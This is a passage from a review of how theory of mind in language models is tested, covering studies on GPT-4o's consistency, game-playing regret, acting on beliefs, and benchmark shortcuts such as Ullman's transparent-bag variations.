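Asking each question separately was reasonable, since in a single conversation GPT-4o could have matched its earlier answers, but it makes the test harder. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of whether a model's reports about itself predict its behavior. They tested 11 leading models and found that when they asked about specific intentions in the same conversation, the reports fitted the behavior about as well as people's do, but that the fit often disappeared across separate conversations. GPT-4o also had to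 answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and a person answering that way might contradict herself too.

### No people, and one model from 2024

No people took these tests. The human-like formula represents what a rational person would predict, and Muchovej and colleagues expected a real theory of mind to produce correlations near 1. Actual people may score well below that. The adults who took BigToM, for example, often made mistakes when they had to infer a belief from an action. If adults also gave rather different answers about fruit and films, GPT-4o's correlation of .48 would be unremarkable. Researchers could test people just to learn how much agreement to expect among one person's answers, without using adults' answers as the answer key again.

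The coherence test brings back a human standard, even though the paper's main argument is that a theory of mind need not be human. A model with an orderly but non-human theory would fit the formula badly. The researchers say that only their tests of abstractness and consistency drop the expectation that a model should resemble people. They could have tested for orderly predictions without the formula, for example by swapping apples and oranges throughout a scene, which should leave Jason's choice of container unchanged.

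They tested one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They chose it because people regarded it as the most advanced widely available model at the time. They expect other language models to perform similarly, arguing that such models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns. The evidence supports a conclusion only about GPT-4o, and Muchovej and colleagues limit theirs to that model in a one-page summary for a 2025 conference.

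No one seems to have published a replication on newer models. Cuzzolin cites the result among other skeptical findings but adds no new test. One obstacle is that the method needs a model's word probabilities, which not all companies provide. Muchovej and colleagues could not test Claude 3.5 for this reason. Researchers could instead ask each question many times and count the answers, but this would cost more.

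GPT-4o's results may not hold for later models. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, gave models tasks in which they had to act on what they and others knew. Models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while later models did as well as people on tasks about someone else's knowledge. The tasks did not check whether a model's predictions agree with its explanations, so a newer model could do well on them and still contradict itself about Jason.

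## The view that models should be judged by how they act on their predictions

If a woman knows that her brother always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, we expect her to play paper, and we see no need to test separately whether she uses what she knows. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have carried this expectation over to language models, where it may be false. A question-and-answer test can show that a model predicts other people correctly, but not that it will use those predictions when it has to act.

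The consistency checks on GPT-4o compared its predictions with its explanations. Riemer and colleagues compare a model's predictions (literal theory of mind) with how well it acts in response to others (functional theory of mind). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this distinction to a "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues call most benchmarks "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind.

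One objection is that we often want only the prediction. A tenant may ask a chatbot how her landlord will react to a letter, then decide herself whether to send it. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for such uses, though they think the tenant would usually welcome a recommendation too. They are mainly concerned about systems that act for us, because a good score on questions could lead us to trust one that acts badly.

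Proponents of this view don't require a model to contain any description of other people's mental states. They think we should define an ability by the problem it solves, whatever the method. Muchovej and colleagues, by contrast, think a theory of mind has to be a theory.

### Loss and regret

To measure the two abilities, Riemer and colleagues have a model play a game against a partner for T rounds. The literal loss is the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted:

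L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ is the partner's action in the first round and â₁ is the model's prediction of it. The function φ turns actions into whatever the researcher cares about, such as the intention behind them, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In these games φ leaves the actions unchanged, and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

The functional regret is the reward the model missed by not playing as well as possible against that partner:

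Δ = (r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)

The model's reward in the first round is r₁, and r₁* is what the best possible player would have earned.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who plays rock 100 times, the best player chooses paper every time and earns 100 points. Someone who tries rock once and scissors once, and then sticks to paper, earns 97, so her regret is 3, or 0.03 a round. Someone who chooses at random earns about 0, so her regret is about 1 a round. Always playing scissors gives the worst possible regret, 2 a round.

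In rock, paper, scissors, game theorists recommend random play against an unknown opponent, because nobody can beat it on average. But against an opponent who has played rock for fifty rounds and continues to do so, random play scores fewer points on average than playing paper. Riemer and colleagues found that several models played roughly at random in such cases.

### A hundred rounds of rock

In the main experiment, the partner played the same move for 100 rounds. The table shows the results for some of the players. The table-based learner is a small program that counts the partner's moves and records which replies worked well.

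| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| LLAMA-2 70B, without chat training | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

LLAMA-2 70B Chat predicted its opponent's next move correctly 92% of the time but played only slightly better than random. This is good evidence for Riemer and colleagues' central claim that we can't infer how a model will act from how well it predicts.

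It is much weaker evidence that the model had a theory of mind and failed to use it. After forty rounds of rock, predicting another rock takes no insight into the partner, and language models learn in training to continue patterns in text. The version of LLAMA-2 without chat training predicted better than the chat version but played worse. The predictions also depended on how the researchers asked for them. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97% to 60% when they posed the same problem as a question, and to 34%, about chance, when they had it reason first.

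Another experiment casts doubt on whether the bad play had much to do with understanding others. Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, LLAMA-3 70B, what the partner's next move would be, so it needed no theory of mind, only the ability to find the winning reply in a list of payoffs. Its regret was 0.24, and 0.15 when they also stressed that it should maximize its reward, still worse than the table-based learner. When they removed the record of earlier rounds from the prompt, its regret rose to 1.28, which is worse than random play.

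They attribute the problem to reasoning over long prompts. This fits their results for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. In that game, LLAMA-3's regret fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 when they removed either the history or the payoffs from the prompt. The explanation fits rock-paper-scissors less well, since removing the history made performance worse.

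### Good play with poor predictions

The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, played slightly better than the table-based learner even though it correctly predicted only 64% of its partner's moves. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been about seven times as high.

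A question-and-answer test would have underrated this model, so the result supports the view that researchers should measure action directly. But it also suggests that a player can do well without predicting anyone, for example by choosing paper again and again because it keeps winning.

Riemer and colleagues then tried partners who copied the model's previous move. The best reply in rock-paper-scissors is to play whatever beats your own last move (rock, then paper, then scissors), which wins every round. The distilled model's regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the table-based learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are larger, it predicted 89% of the copying partner's moves, yet its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the table-based learner. Against such a partner, a good player has to plan for the effect of her own choices as well as predict the next move, because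 a betrayal raises her payoff now but lowers it in the next round, when the partner copies it.

But the model did better against a copying partner in the third game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Its regret was 0.05, compared with 0.47 for the table-based learner. Its skill seems to have depended on the game and partner, which is a reason to doubt that a few games can measure a general ability to adapt.

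All these models are old. LLAMA-2 came out in 2023 and the distilled DeepSeek model in early 2025, and GPT-5 has since outperformed people at Sohail and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. Three studies from 2026 help to answer the separate question of whether newer models' actions still fail to match their predictions.

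### Planting a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), the model has to create the kind of situation that the Sally-Anne test describes. A typical goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The model can move people and objects between rooms. It should bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to reception.

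Slater and colleagues gave six models 600 such tasks, some of which combined two or three goals. Forty people did 15 tasks each. The researchers also wrote an ordinary question version of each task, in which a model reads a story that achieves the goals and answers questions about who believes what. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly.

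| Respondent | Passed the question version | Achieved the goals by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

(The other two models, both older and smaller, achieved almost nothing by acting.)

This is better evidence for Riemer and colleagues' position than their own games. The models are newer, the questions and actions concern the same situations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the four on the questions but worst at acting. Anyone who had used the questions to choose a model for this job would have chosen the worst of the four. GPT-5 also completed 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, so the questions don't measure something a model has to master before it can act.

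Models may score lower on acting because they have trouble planning rather than trouble tracking beliefs. A model can answer questions one at a time, but it has to achieve all the goals together, and a step that achieves one may undo another. And since characters in this world believe exactly what they last saw, a model could succeed by keeping a list of who was in which room.

GPT-5's lead over people is less certain than it looks. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-based pilot, so the researchers gave them a picture of the rooms and let them drag characters around. Each person had one attempt at each task and received modest pay. People's success also varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding.

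### Passing on what you know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between answering and acting. The models tested control characters in a simulated house, usually three at a time. Each character has private information, can't enter certain rooms and may send only a few messages. In one task, only the first character knows that a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43, which is in a kitchen it can't enter. It spends fifteen turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, the second character guesses cabinet 40, and the third puts the frame there. The first character then sends its message, too late for anyone to move the frame.

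At the end of each attempt, the researchers ask the characters what the others know. On the hard half of the benchmark, seven models, including GPT-5.4, answered correctly in 45% of attempts on average. None completed any task in all three attempts, so the headline score is 0.0%.

The two figures use different scoring rules. If we count single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the tasks and answered correctly 45% of the time. If we require success on all three attempts, the figures are 0% and about 16%. The gap is large under either rule, but "0.0%" overstates it.

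The way the hard tasks were written also tends to lower scores for acting relative to answering. An AI agent wrote them from examples, 90% of which earlier models had failed to complete. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out, but not for hard questions. On the standard half, where earlier models had failed 80% of the examples, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. Gemini Flash, for instance, completed 42.5% of the tasks and answered correctly 27.5% of the time.

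Juneja and colleagues tried to rule out other causes of failure. They dropped every task that models could not complete when all the characters knew everything, so trouble with physical actions, such as opening cabinets, is an unlikely explanation. They also read through 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge. At least one of their examples is questionable. The team needed a fridge to be open, but one character's private instructions were to have it closed, and that character announced that it would close the fridge and did. It may have understood its teammates but followed its own instructions. Many people might also waste their only message, but the main results include no human score for comparison.

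### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two people trying to meet in a strange town might both go to the main railway station. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) presents a game built on this idea. Two copies of a model each play a character, for example a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on what the two players know about each other.

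| What the players know | Best word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It suits both jobs. |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's job, but not the reverse | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim at a tailor's word, so the tailor has to give way. |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It favors neither job. |

In every version, both players know exactly who knows what.

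Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best word almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, chose it in 20–30% of games in the second version. Two players picking words at random would both pick the best one in 6% of games. In the third version, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

The written reasoning showed two kinds of failure. Often a model was wrong about what a player knew, for instance by assuming that the surgeon knew about the tailor. In many other games it correctly described what both players knew but still chose a word that didn't match. Riemer and colleagues describe the second kind of failure. The first is a failure of literal theory of mind, so bad play in this game doesn't by itself show that a model fails to act on what it knows.

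Rocca and colleagues call the study a pilot, with ten scenarios and no human players so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best score, but it also wrote the scenarios and judged the reasoning. A model that picks the words may well find its own associations easy to guess.

The game also shows that a reward doesn't always replace the answer key. If both players choose "fabric", they win, but the researchers count this as accidental because they think rational players would have chosen something else. They may be right. Two people who knew nothing about each other might also settle on "stitches", since it connects two of the other words.

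### What users want

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* that, because most language models end up in products, researchers should find out which kinds of mind-reading users need and build tests from that. A driver may want no mind-reading from a navigation system. Another user may find it creepy if an assistant guesses her thoughts correctly every time, but a test based on correct answers would give that assistant full marks.

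They would also let a model come to understand the user gradually. People often misunderstand each other at first and correct the mistake a few sentences later, so a test could count how many exchanges the model needs. This is a position paper with no experiment, and it leaves a problem unsolved. Users may be happiest with an assistant that takes a flattering view of them, so researchers would still need some way to check whether it had understood them correctly.

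### What a reward can settle

The main attraction of judging models by their actions is that the result can supply the ground truth. Researchers don't have to survey adults about what the rock player is thinking, because the payoffs determine which reply was best. This is especially useful when the partner is another machine, because adults may have no reliable intuitions about its "beliefs".

A table-based learner, which only records moves and rewards, did better at rock-paper-scissors than every LLAMA model. Riemer and colleagues can accept this result because they care about the behavior, not the method. Most people would rather say that the game doesn't require a theory of mind.

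The same problem arises with a task that seems to depend much more on understanding others. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, OpenAI's o3 had to reveal some facts and hold back others to persuade a partner to choose a particular policy. When the partner was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the program knew and valued. If it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well either way. But o3 persuaded more human partners than human persuaders did, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see what they knew and valued. It may have relied on rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. o3 would pass if it were judged by its success with people, even though the test with the program suggests it's bad at finding out what someone thinks.

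Comparing a model's choices with and without information about its partner helps show whether it has trouble inferring that information or using it. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. In a small test of 54 decisions, it made the best choice 67% of the time on its own and 96% of the time when told what its opponent believed. When it had to report that belief itself, in a separate set of games, its reports were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. LLAMA-3 had been unable to make full use of even its partner's actual next move, whereas GPT-5.4 could use the information but had trouble inferring it. GPT-5.4's difficulty is closer to a failure of theory of mind.

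Programmed opponents make such comparisons possible. They also make regret easy to calculate, because the researcher knows the best reply, which nobody knows when the model is dealing with a real landlord or customer. Researchers can still add up the model's rewards in those cases, as Riemer and colleagues suggest for complex tasks, but a total of 40 points means little unless we know what a good player would have earned. The obvious way to find out is to have people play too. This brings back a human baseline, though people's answers still don't determine which answers count as correct.

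## Do passes and failures reflect theory of mind?

Supporters of all four standards draw conclusions from test scores. Those conclusions hold only if respondents pass because they have the ability being tested and fail because they lack it. But a model could pass the Sally-Anne test because the answer was in its training data, or fail on a harder story because it has not learned that people can see through glass.

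### Two criteria for a test

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before language models. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* (2020), Quesque and Rossetti reviewed the classic tests and concluded that most don't require representing another person's mental state. They proposed two criteria for a theory-of-mind test, which several benchmark papers now cite.

A test meets the "non-merging" criterion if it requires respondents to keep the other person's mental state apart from their own. In an example from *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark of conversations, a man and his sister both think the TV remote is on the sofa. If he says that she thinks it is there, he may be reporting her belief or just his own. The "mentalizing" criterion requires that no simpler process can explain success. *SimpleToM* (2024), a benchmark of short stories, names learned association as one such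 process.

Quesque and Rossetti accept false-belief tasks as adequate, according to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*. They are less satisfied with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose a word for the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* explains that people can do this by recognizing and sorting expressions.

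Whether a test meets the mentalizing criterion depends on who takes it. A language model's training data probably included hundreds of discussions of the Sally-Anne test, which a four-year-old who points to Sally's basket can't have read. Researchers therefore have to rule out shortcuts that are available to a model but not to a child, rather than simply adopt psychologists' judgments about which tests meet the criterion.

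### Passing for the wrong reasons

The most obvious way a model could pass without theory of mind is by remembering the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes how Kosinski tried to prevent this by having a research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose write 40 new tasks. But a model can still recognize a familiar plot in new wording. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, researchers at Leiden University found that models wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. The researchers doubt that this recognition explains the models' good scores, because the models also did well on other kinds of task. That is a reasonable argument about the other tasks, but it doesn't rule out memory on the false-belief stories.

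A company can also patch a model after someone publishes its failures. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and think it is harder to deal with than ordinary contamination. A researcher can avoid old test items by writing new ones, but if she types them into a model that runs on the company's computers, the company can train the next version on them. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, since a downloaded copy doesn't change. However, researchers who test only those models learn nothing about the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

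Other shortcuts come from the items themselves. A correct option may share more words with the question than the wrong ones do, so *FANToM* includes wrong options that share many words with the conversation. A model can also use general knowledge to answer correctly. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model that knows only where people keep forks will correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen, but it would answer incorrectly if the two rooms were swapped.

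Even a single verb can act as a cue. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested the open-weight Olmo2 models on 192 passages. In each, one character moves an object, and another either sees this or doesn't. The model then completes a final sentence about where the second character "thinks" the object is or "looks for" it. After the main phase of training, only the two larger models beat chance on the false-belief passages, and only when the sentence contained "thinks". With "looks for", they did worse than chance.

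The word "thinks" also made the models more likely to choose the old location when the character had watched the object being moved. English speakers may share some of this tendency, since "Dave thinks the book is in the box" suggests that Dave is wrong. But a respondent who relies on that suggestion isn't tracking what Dave saw. The largest model also made mistakes about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. Its answers about her changed depending on what the other character knew.

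### A check for machines

Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, surveyed 16 studies that tested theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their items for problems that a person would notice. Fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine would exploit, and none of those found models outperforming people. Five studies put models ahead of people on at least one measure, and all five had skipped the check. (One of them, *SimpleToM*, had no human score, so Soubki and Rambow guessed what people would get.)

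The five include the studies by Strachan and colleagues and by Street and colleagues, which provide much of the evidence that models perform at an adult level. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the tests models do well on are easier, probably because they contain such patterns.

Soubki and Rambow's survey alone doesn't establish this. Researchers who look for machine shortcuts tend to remove or rewrite items that models find easy, and models may have answered some of those for good reasons. Models would then score below people partly because of how the researchers chose the items. Soubki and Rambow are also rather harsh on Strachan and colleagues, whose follow-up stories with three endings showed that LLaMA2-70B always gave the same answer. That is surely a check for a machine shortcut. One check that Soubki and Rambow recommend, training a small model on part of the benchmark and testing it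 on the rest, is hardly possible with the 70 statements that Street and colleagues used.

Soubki and Rambow ran this check on four larger benchmarks, using three small, old models (BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5), each with fewer than 250 million parameters. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Had earlier results put models ahead of people? | Small models after training |
|---|---|---|
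| *SimpleToM* | Yes (a guess) | 97–100% |
| BigToM | Yes | 93–97% |
| *FANToM*, multiple choice and yes/no questions | No | 49–66% |
| Common-ToM | No | 61% |

Few people would credit BERT with a theory of mind, so something simpler must be enough to do well on SimpleToM and BigToM, at least after training on the rest of the benchmark. This is the best evidence in the paper, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 used the same shortcut, because GPT-4 normally answers without having seen thousands of similar items with their answers. The result does make a high score on these two benchmarks weaker evidence of theory of mind than it seemed. Soubki and Rambow recommend that everyone who builds a benchmark run this check, but they warn that passing it doesn't prove a benchmark is free of shortcuts.

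### The transparent bag

Failures are no easier to interpret. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports the best-known ones. In one test, Ullman changed Kosinski's story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, by making the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she shouldn't believe the label. The table covers the altered story line by line.

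| Line | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The bag is full of popcorn. | The real contents. |
| There is no chocolate in it. | Rules out chocolate, but also mentions it. |
| The bag is transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". (new) | Should settle the matter, though "you" is not Sam. |
| Yet the label reads "chocolate" and not "popcorn". | "Yet" hints that the label will mislead someone. |
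| Sam finds the bag. | Puts her in front of the popcorn. |
| She has never seen it before. | In the original, this rules out earlier knowledge. Here it makes no difference. |
| She can't see what is inside. (removed) | In the original, this makes her depend on the label. |
| Sam reads the label. | In the original, her only evidence. Here it is redundant. |

GPT-3.5 then had to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

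It did better on a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, where it rated "popcorn" more likely than "chocolate", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure on this sentence too, but later found that he had typed an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". With that space, the model rated "chocolate" more likely. Because a stray space can reverse an answer, a pass or failure on a single story is weak evidence of what a model understands.

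Ullman tested seven other alterations, though, and GPT-3.5 got the belief question wrong in all of them. In one, Sam can't read. In another, she filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself. In a story based on the Sally-Anne test, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, and the model predicted that Mark himself thinks the cat is in the basket. This last error is the hardest to excuse, since the story adds no glass, phone calls or other complications.

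Some of the other stories are less clear and could confuse a careful reader. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains either popcorn or chocolate, yet those were the model's only sensible options. In another story, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, but the story still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

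Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 had probably not learned anything like theory of mind. He argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes, just as getting one multiplication badly wrong can show that a machine has only memorized answers.

But success on the altered stories would not have shown theory of mind either. Except where Sam can't read, the correct answer is where the object really is, so a model that ignored Sam and John and reported the facts would pass. The altered stories therefore fail the non-merging criterion on their own. They are informative only alongside the originals, which such a model would fail.

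### Why the models failed

GPT-3.5's answer about the transparent bag has two main explanations besides a lack of theory of mind. The first is an auxiliary demand, which is something a test item requires other than the ability being tested. To answer correctly, a model has to know that people can see through transparent plastic. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that models trained only on text have never seen a transparent bag.

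The other is misleading emphasis. Children watching dolls decide for themselves what matters, but readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, think that saying Sam reads the label, even when it makes no difference, could therefore lead a reader, human or machine, to expect that the label will fool her. Training a model to be helpful may make this worse by teaching it to find a purpose in everything it reads.

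Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, separated some of these explanations by adding one inference at a time to the story. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They used 14 such stories and asked each question 20 times. Guessing would score 50%.

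| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (transparent container) | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
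| She reads, looks, and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so the models' errors probably weren't due to vocabulary. Adding that Anna looked at the container helped a little. Adding that she recognized the contents helped GPT-4 much more. The score fell to 27% when that sentence instead said she recognized what the label says, so the improvement wasn't due to the extra length. Pi and colleagues infer that GPT-4 fails because it doesn't connect looking at something with recognizing it.

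The results also count against one version of the emphasis explanation. If GPT-4 chose "jam" because the label came last, it should have done better when Anna read the label first and then looked, but it improved by only four points. The experiment can't rule out other kinds of misleading emphasis, since every version still mentions the false label.

Pi and colleagues show convincingly that GPT-4 was not just matching the word "label" to a false belief, because its answer changed when the story stated that Anna recognized the ice cream. It is less clear that this excuses the model's failure when the statement was missing. With the statement in the story, the model no longer has to infer that someone who looks at ice cream knows it is ice cream. Psychologists test this step from perception to belief in young children as part of theory of mind, and CogToM's See-Know Task tests it in models.

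Whether GPT-4 failed for a reason other than a lack of theory of mind therefore depends on what we count as theory of mind. If it covers only reasoning from what a person has already perceived and recognized, GPT-4 had some theory of mind but lacked a piece of common sense. If it also includes working out what a person knows from what they see, which seems more natural, Ullman was right that GPT-4's theory of mind was missing something, though less than he suggested.

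Other failures are easier to excuse. In the curse-of-knowledge task that GPT-5 passed, the containers change places while the character is away. In some conditions, GPT-4o's answers in the *Proceedings* were either completely right or put all the probability on the container that now stood where the right one had been. In the second case, GPT-4o seems to have understood that the character's belief was out of date but assumed that she would remember the position rather than the container, so its mistake was as much about the containers as about her mind.

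### People and newer models

Ullman assumed that his changes to the stories would not trouble people, but the participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* failed half of the altered stories. Hu and colleagues report that the models did even worse.

People have theory of mind and still failed, so the stories must also demand something else. A failure alone therefore can't show that a model lacks theory of mind. This weakens Ullman's rule that a few failures outweigh many successes, unless we apply it to people too. Excusing people but not models would be an example of the anthropocentric bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe. But the extra demands don't obviously explain why models did worse than people. Those demands may be harder for a model, which has never seen a bag, or the models may have had less theory of mind.

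Newer models do much better on some alterations and no better on others. The Leiden researchers wrote new stories for seven of Ullman's eight alterations, with two questions each. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reason before they answer. The table compares these four models' average score with GPT-3.5's results on Ullman's own stories.

| Alteration | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief | Average score of the four newer models |
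|---|---|---|
| Labeled bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 81% |
| A friend tells Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled and labeled the bag herself | 87% | 88% |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| John knows that Mark will move the object | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved it | 99% | not tested |

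(The newer models could earn half marks for an answer that came close or that they later corrected.)

In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Anyone who walks in can see the flower. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Recognizing the plot might have helped Claude with an ordinary story, but here it led to the wrong answer.

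The Leiden researchers suggest that the changes in the two failed rows are obvious only to someone who can picture the room. This doesn't explain why the same models passed the transparent bag, which also has to be pictured. Ullman's bag may have become famous enough by 2025 that the models had learned about it, while the glass containers had attracted less attention. Or a character who leaves and comes back may be a stronger sign of a false-belief task than a label is. The questions may also be unclear, since a boy who comes home wanting his flower could well start toward the chest before he notices the suitcase. No people took these tests, so we can't tell how many would have agreed with Claude.

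Reasoning raised Claude's average score from 50% to 71%, by the table's scoring. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer. They think that reasoning helps models find answers they could already reach and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's changed answer fits this view, but a model may also change its answer just because someone questions it.

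With so few stories, these results are only a rough guide even to the models of 2025, let alone newer ones.

### Do the tests agree?

If several tests measure the same ability, respondents who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. It is doubtful that theory-of-mind tests show this pattern even in people. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, cites Warnell and Redcay (2019) as evidence that the tests don't capture a single ability, and raises the possibility that they partly measure general intelligence. Rivière and colleagues note that, in humans, false-belief scores agree only to a limited extent with other measures.

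Low agreement between tests could mean that theory of mind is several abilities, or that the tests are noisy. *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations* pools figures for how well the items within each test agree with one another, where 1 is perfect. For people without a diagnosis, the figure is 0.55 for the Hinting Task and 0.63, from a single study, for the revised Strange Stories. Noise limits how strongly tests can correlate, so even if these two tests measured exactly the same thing, their scores should correlate at only about 0.59 (the square root of 0.55 × 0.63). The Faux Pas Test is more consistent, at 0.89. Weak correlations among human tests therefore don't by themselves prove that there is no single ability.

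The four leading models ranked in nearly opposite orders on the question and action versions of Slater and colleagues' tasks, although the difference between the two lowest scorers on the action version could easily have been due to chance.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues looked directly for disagreement between tests in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (August 2026). They reported results on two established psychological tests for nine models that accept images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

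In the Director Task, the model is shown three blocks on a table. A partition hides the largest from a "director" on the far side, who asks the model to move the largest block. He must mean the medium one, since he can't see the largest. The nine models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71% of the time, but chose the right block only 12% of the time. Seven never chose it, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. When the researchers had the models list the blocks the director could see before choosing, they chose the right block 59% of the time.

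This looks like a real failure to use what the models knew about another person's view. Seven of the models also took a version with no partition, and each almost always picked the right block, so they understood "largest" and could see the blocks well enough. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and adults make mistakes on this task too. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, adults reached for the object that only they could see 24% of the time, and six-year-olds did so 52% of the time.

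The other test uses short films of two triangles, one of which may be coaxing or mocking the other. Respondents describe what they see, and a judge scores each description from 0 to 5 for how far it refers to intentions. Typical adults average 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. The nine models averaged 2.3.

Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that eight of the nine models resemble typical adults on the Director Task but autistic adults on the triangles, so no single human profile fits them. This claim is very weak because of how they measure resemblance. For the Director Task, they subtract a model's score for choosing the right block from its score for listing the blocks the director can see, then compare the difference with that of each human group. Kimi K2.6 listed the blocks correctly in only 5 of 12 scenes and never chose the right one. Its difference is 0.42, almost the same as the typical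 adults' 0.44, so it comes out as the most similar to typical adults of the nine models despite doing badly on both parts. Gemini 3.0 Pro got everything right, so its difference is 0 and it comes out closest to autistic adults. Zhang and colleagues dismiss only Gemini's result as an artifact, although they calculated the other models' results in the same way.

The rank correlation between the two tests (−0.19) uses the same differences, and it would mean little with only nine models anyway. The triangles test is also a poor choice for this purpose. According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, it fails Quesque and Rossetti's criteria because people can do it by recognizing kinds of movement. The models saw 16 still frames instead of each film, and in a check on four of them, showing the frames in reverse order barely changed the average score. The study is much better evidence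 about the Director Task than about whether theory of mind in models is one ability or several.

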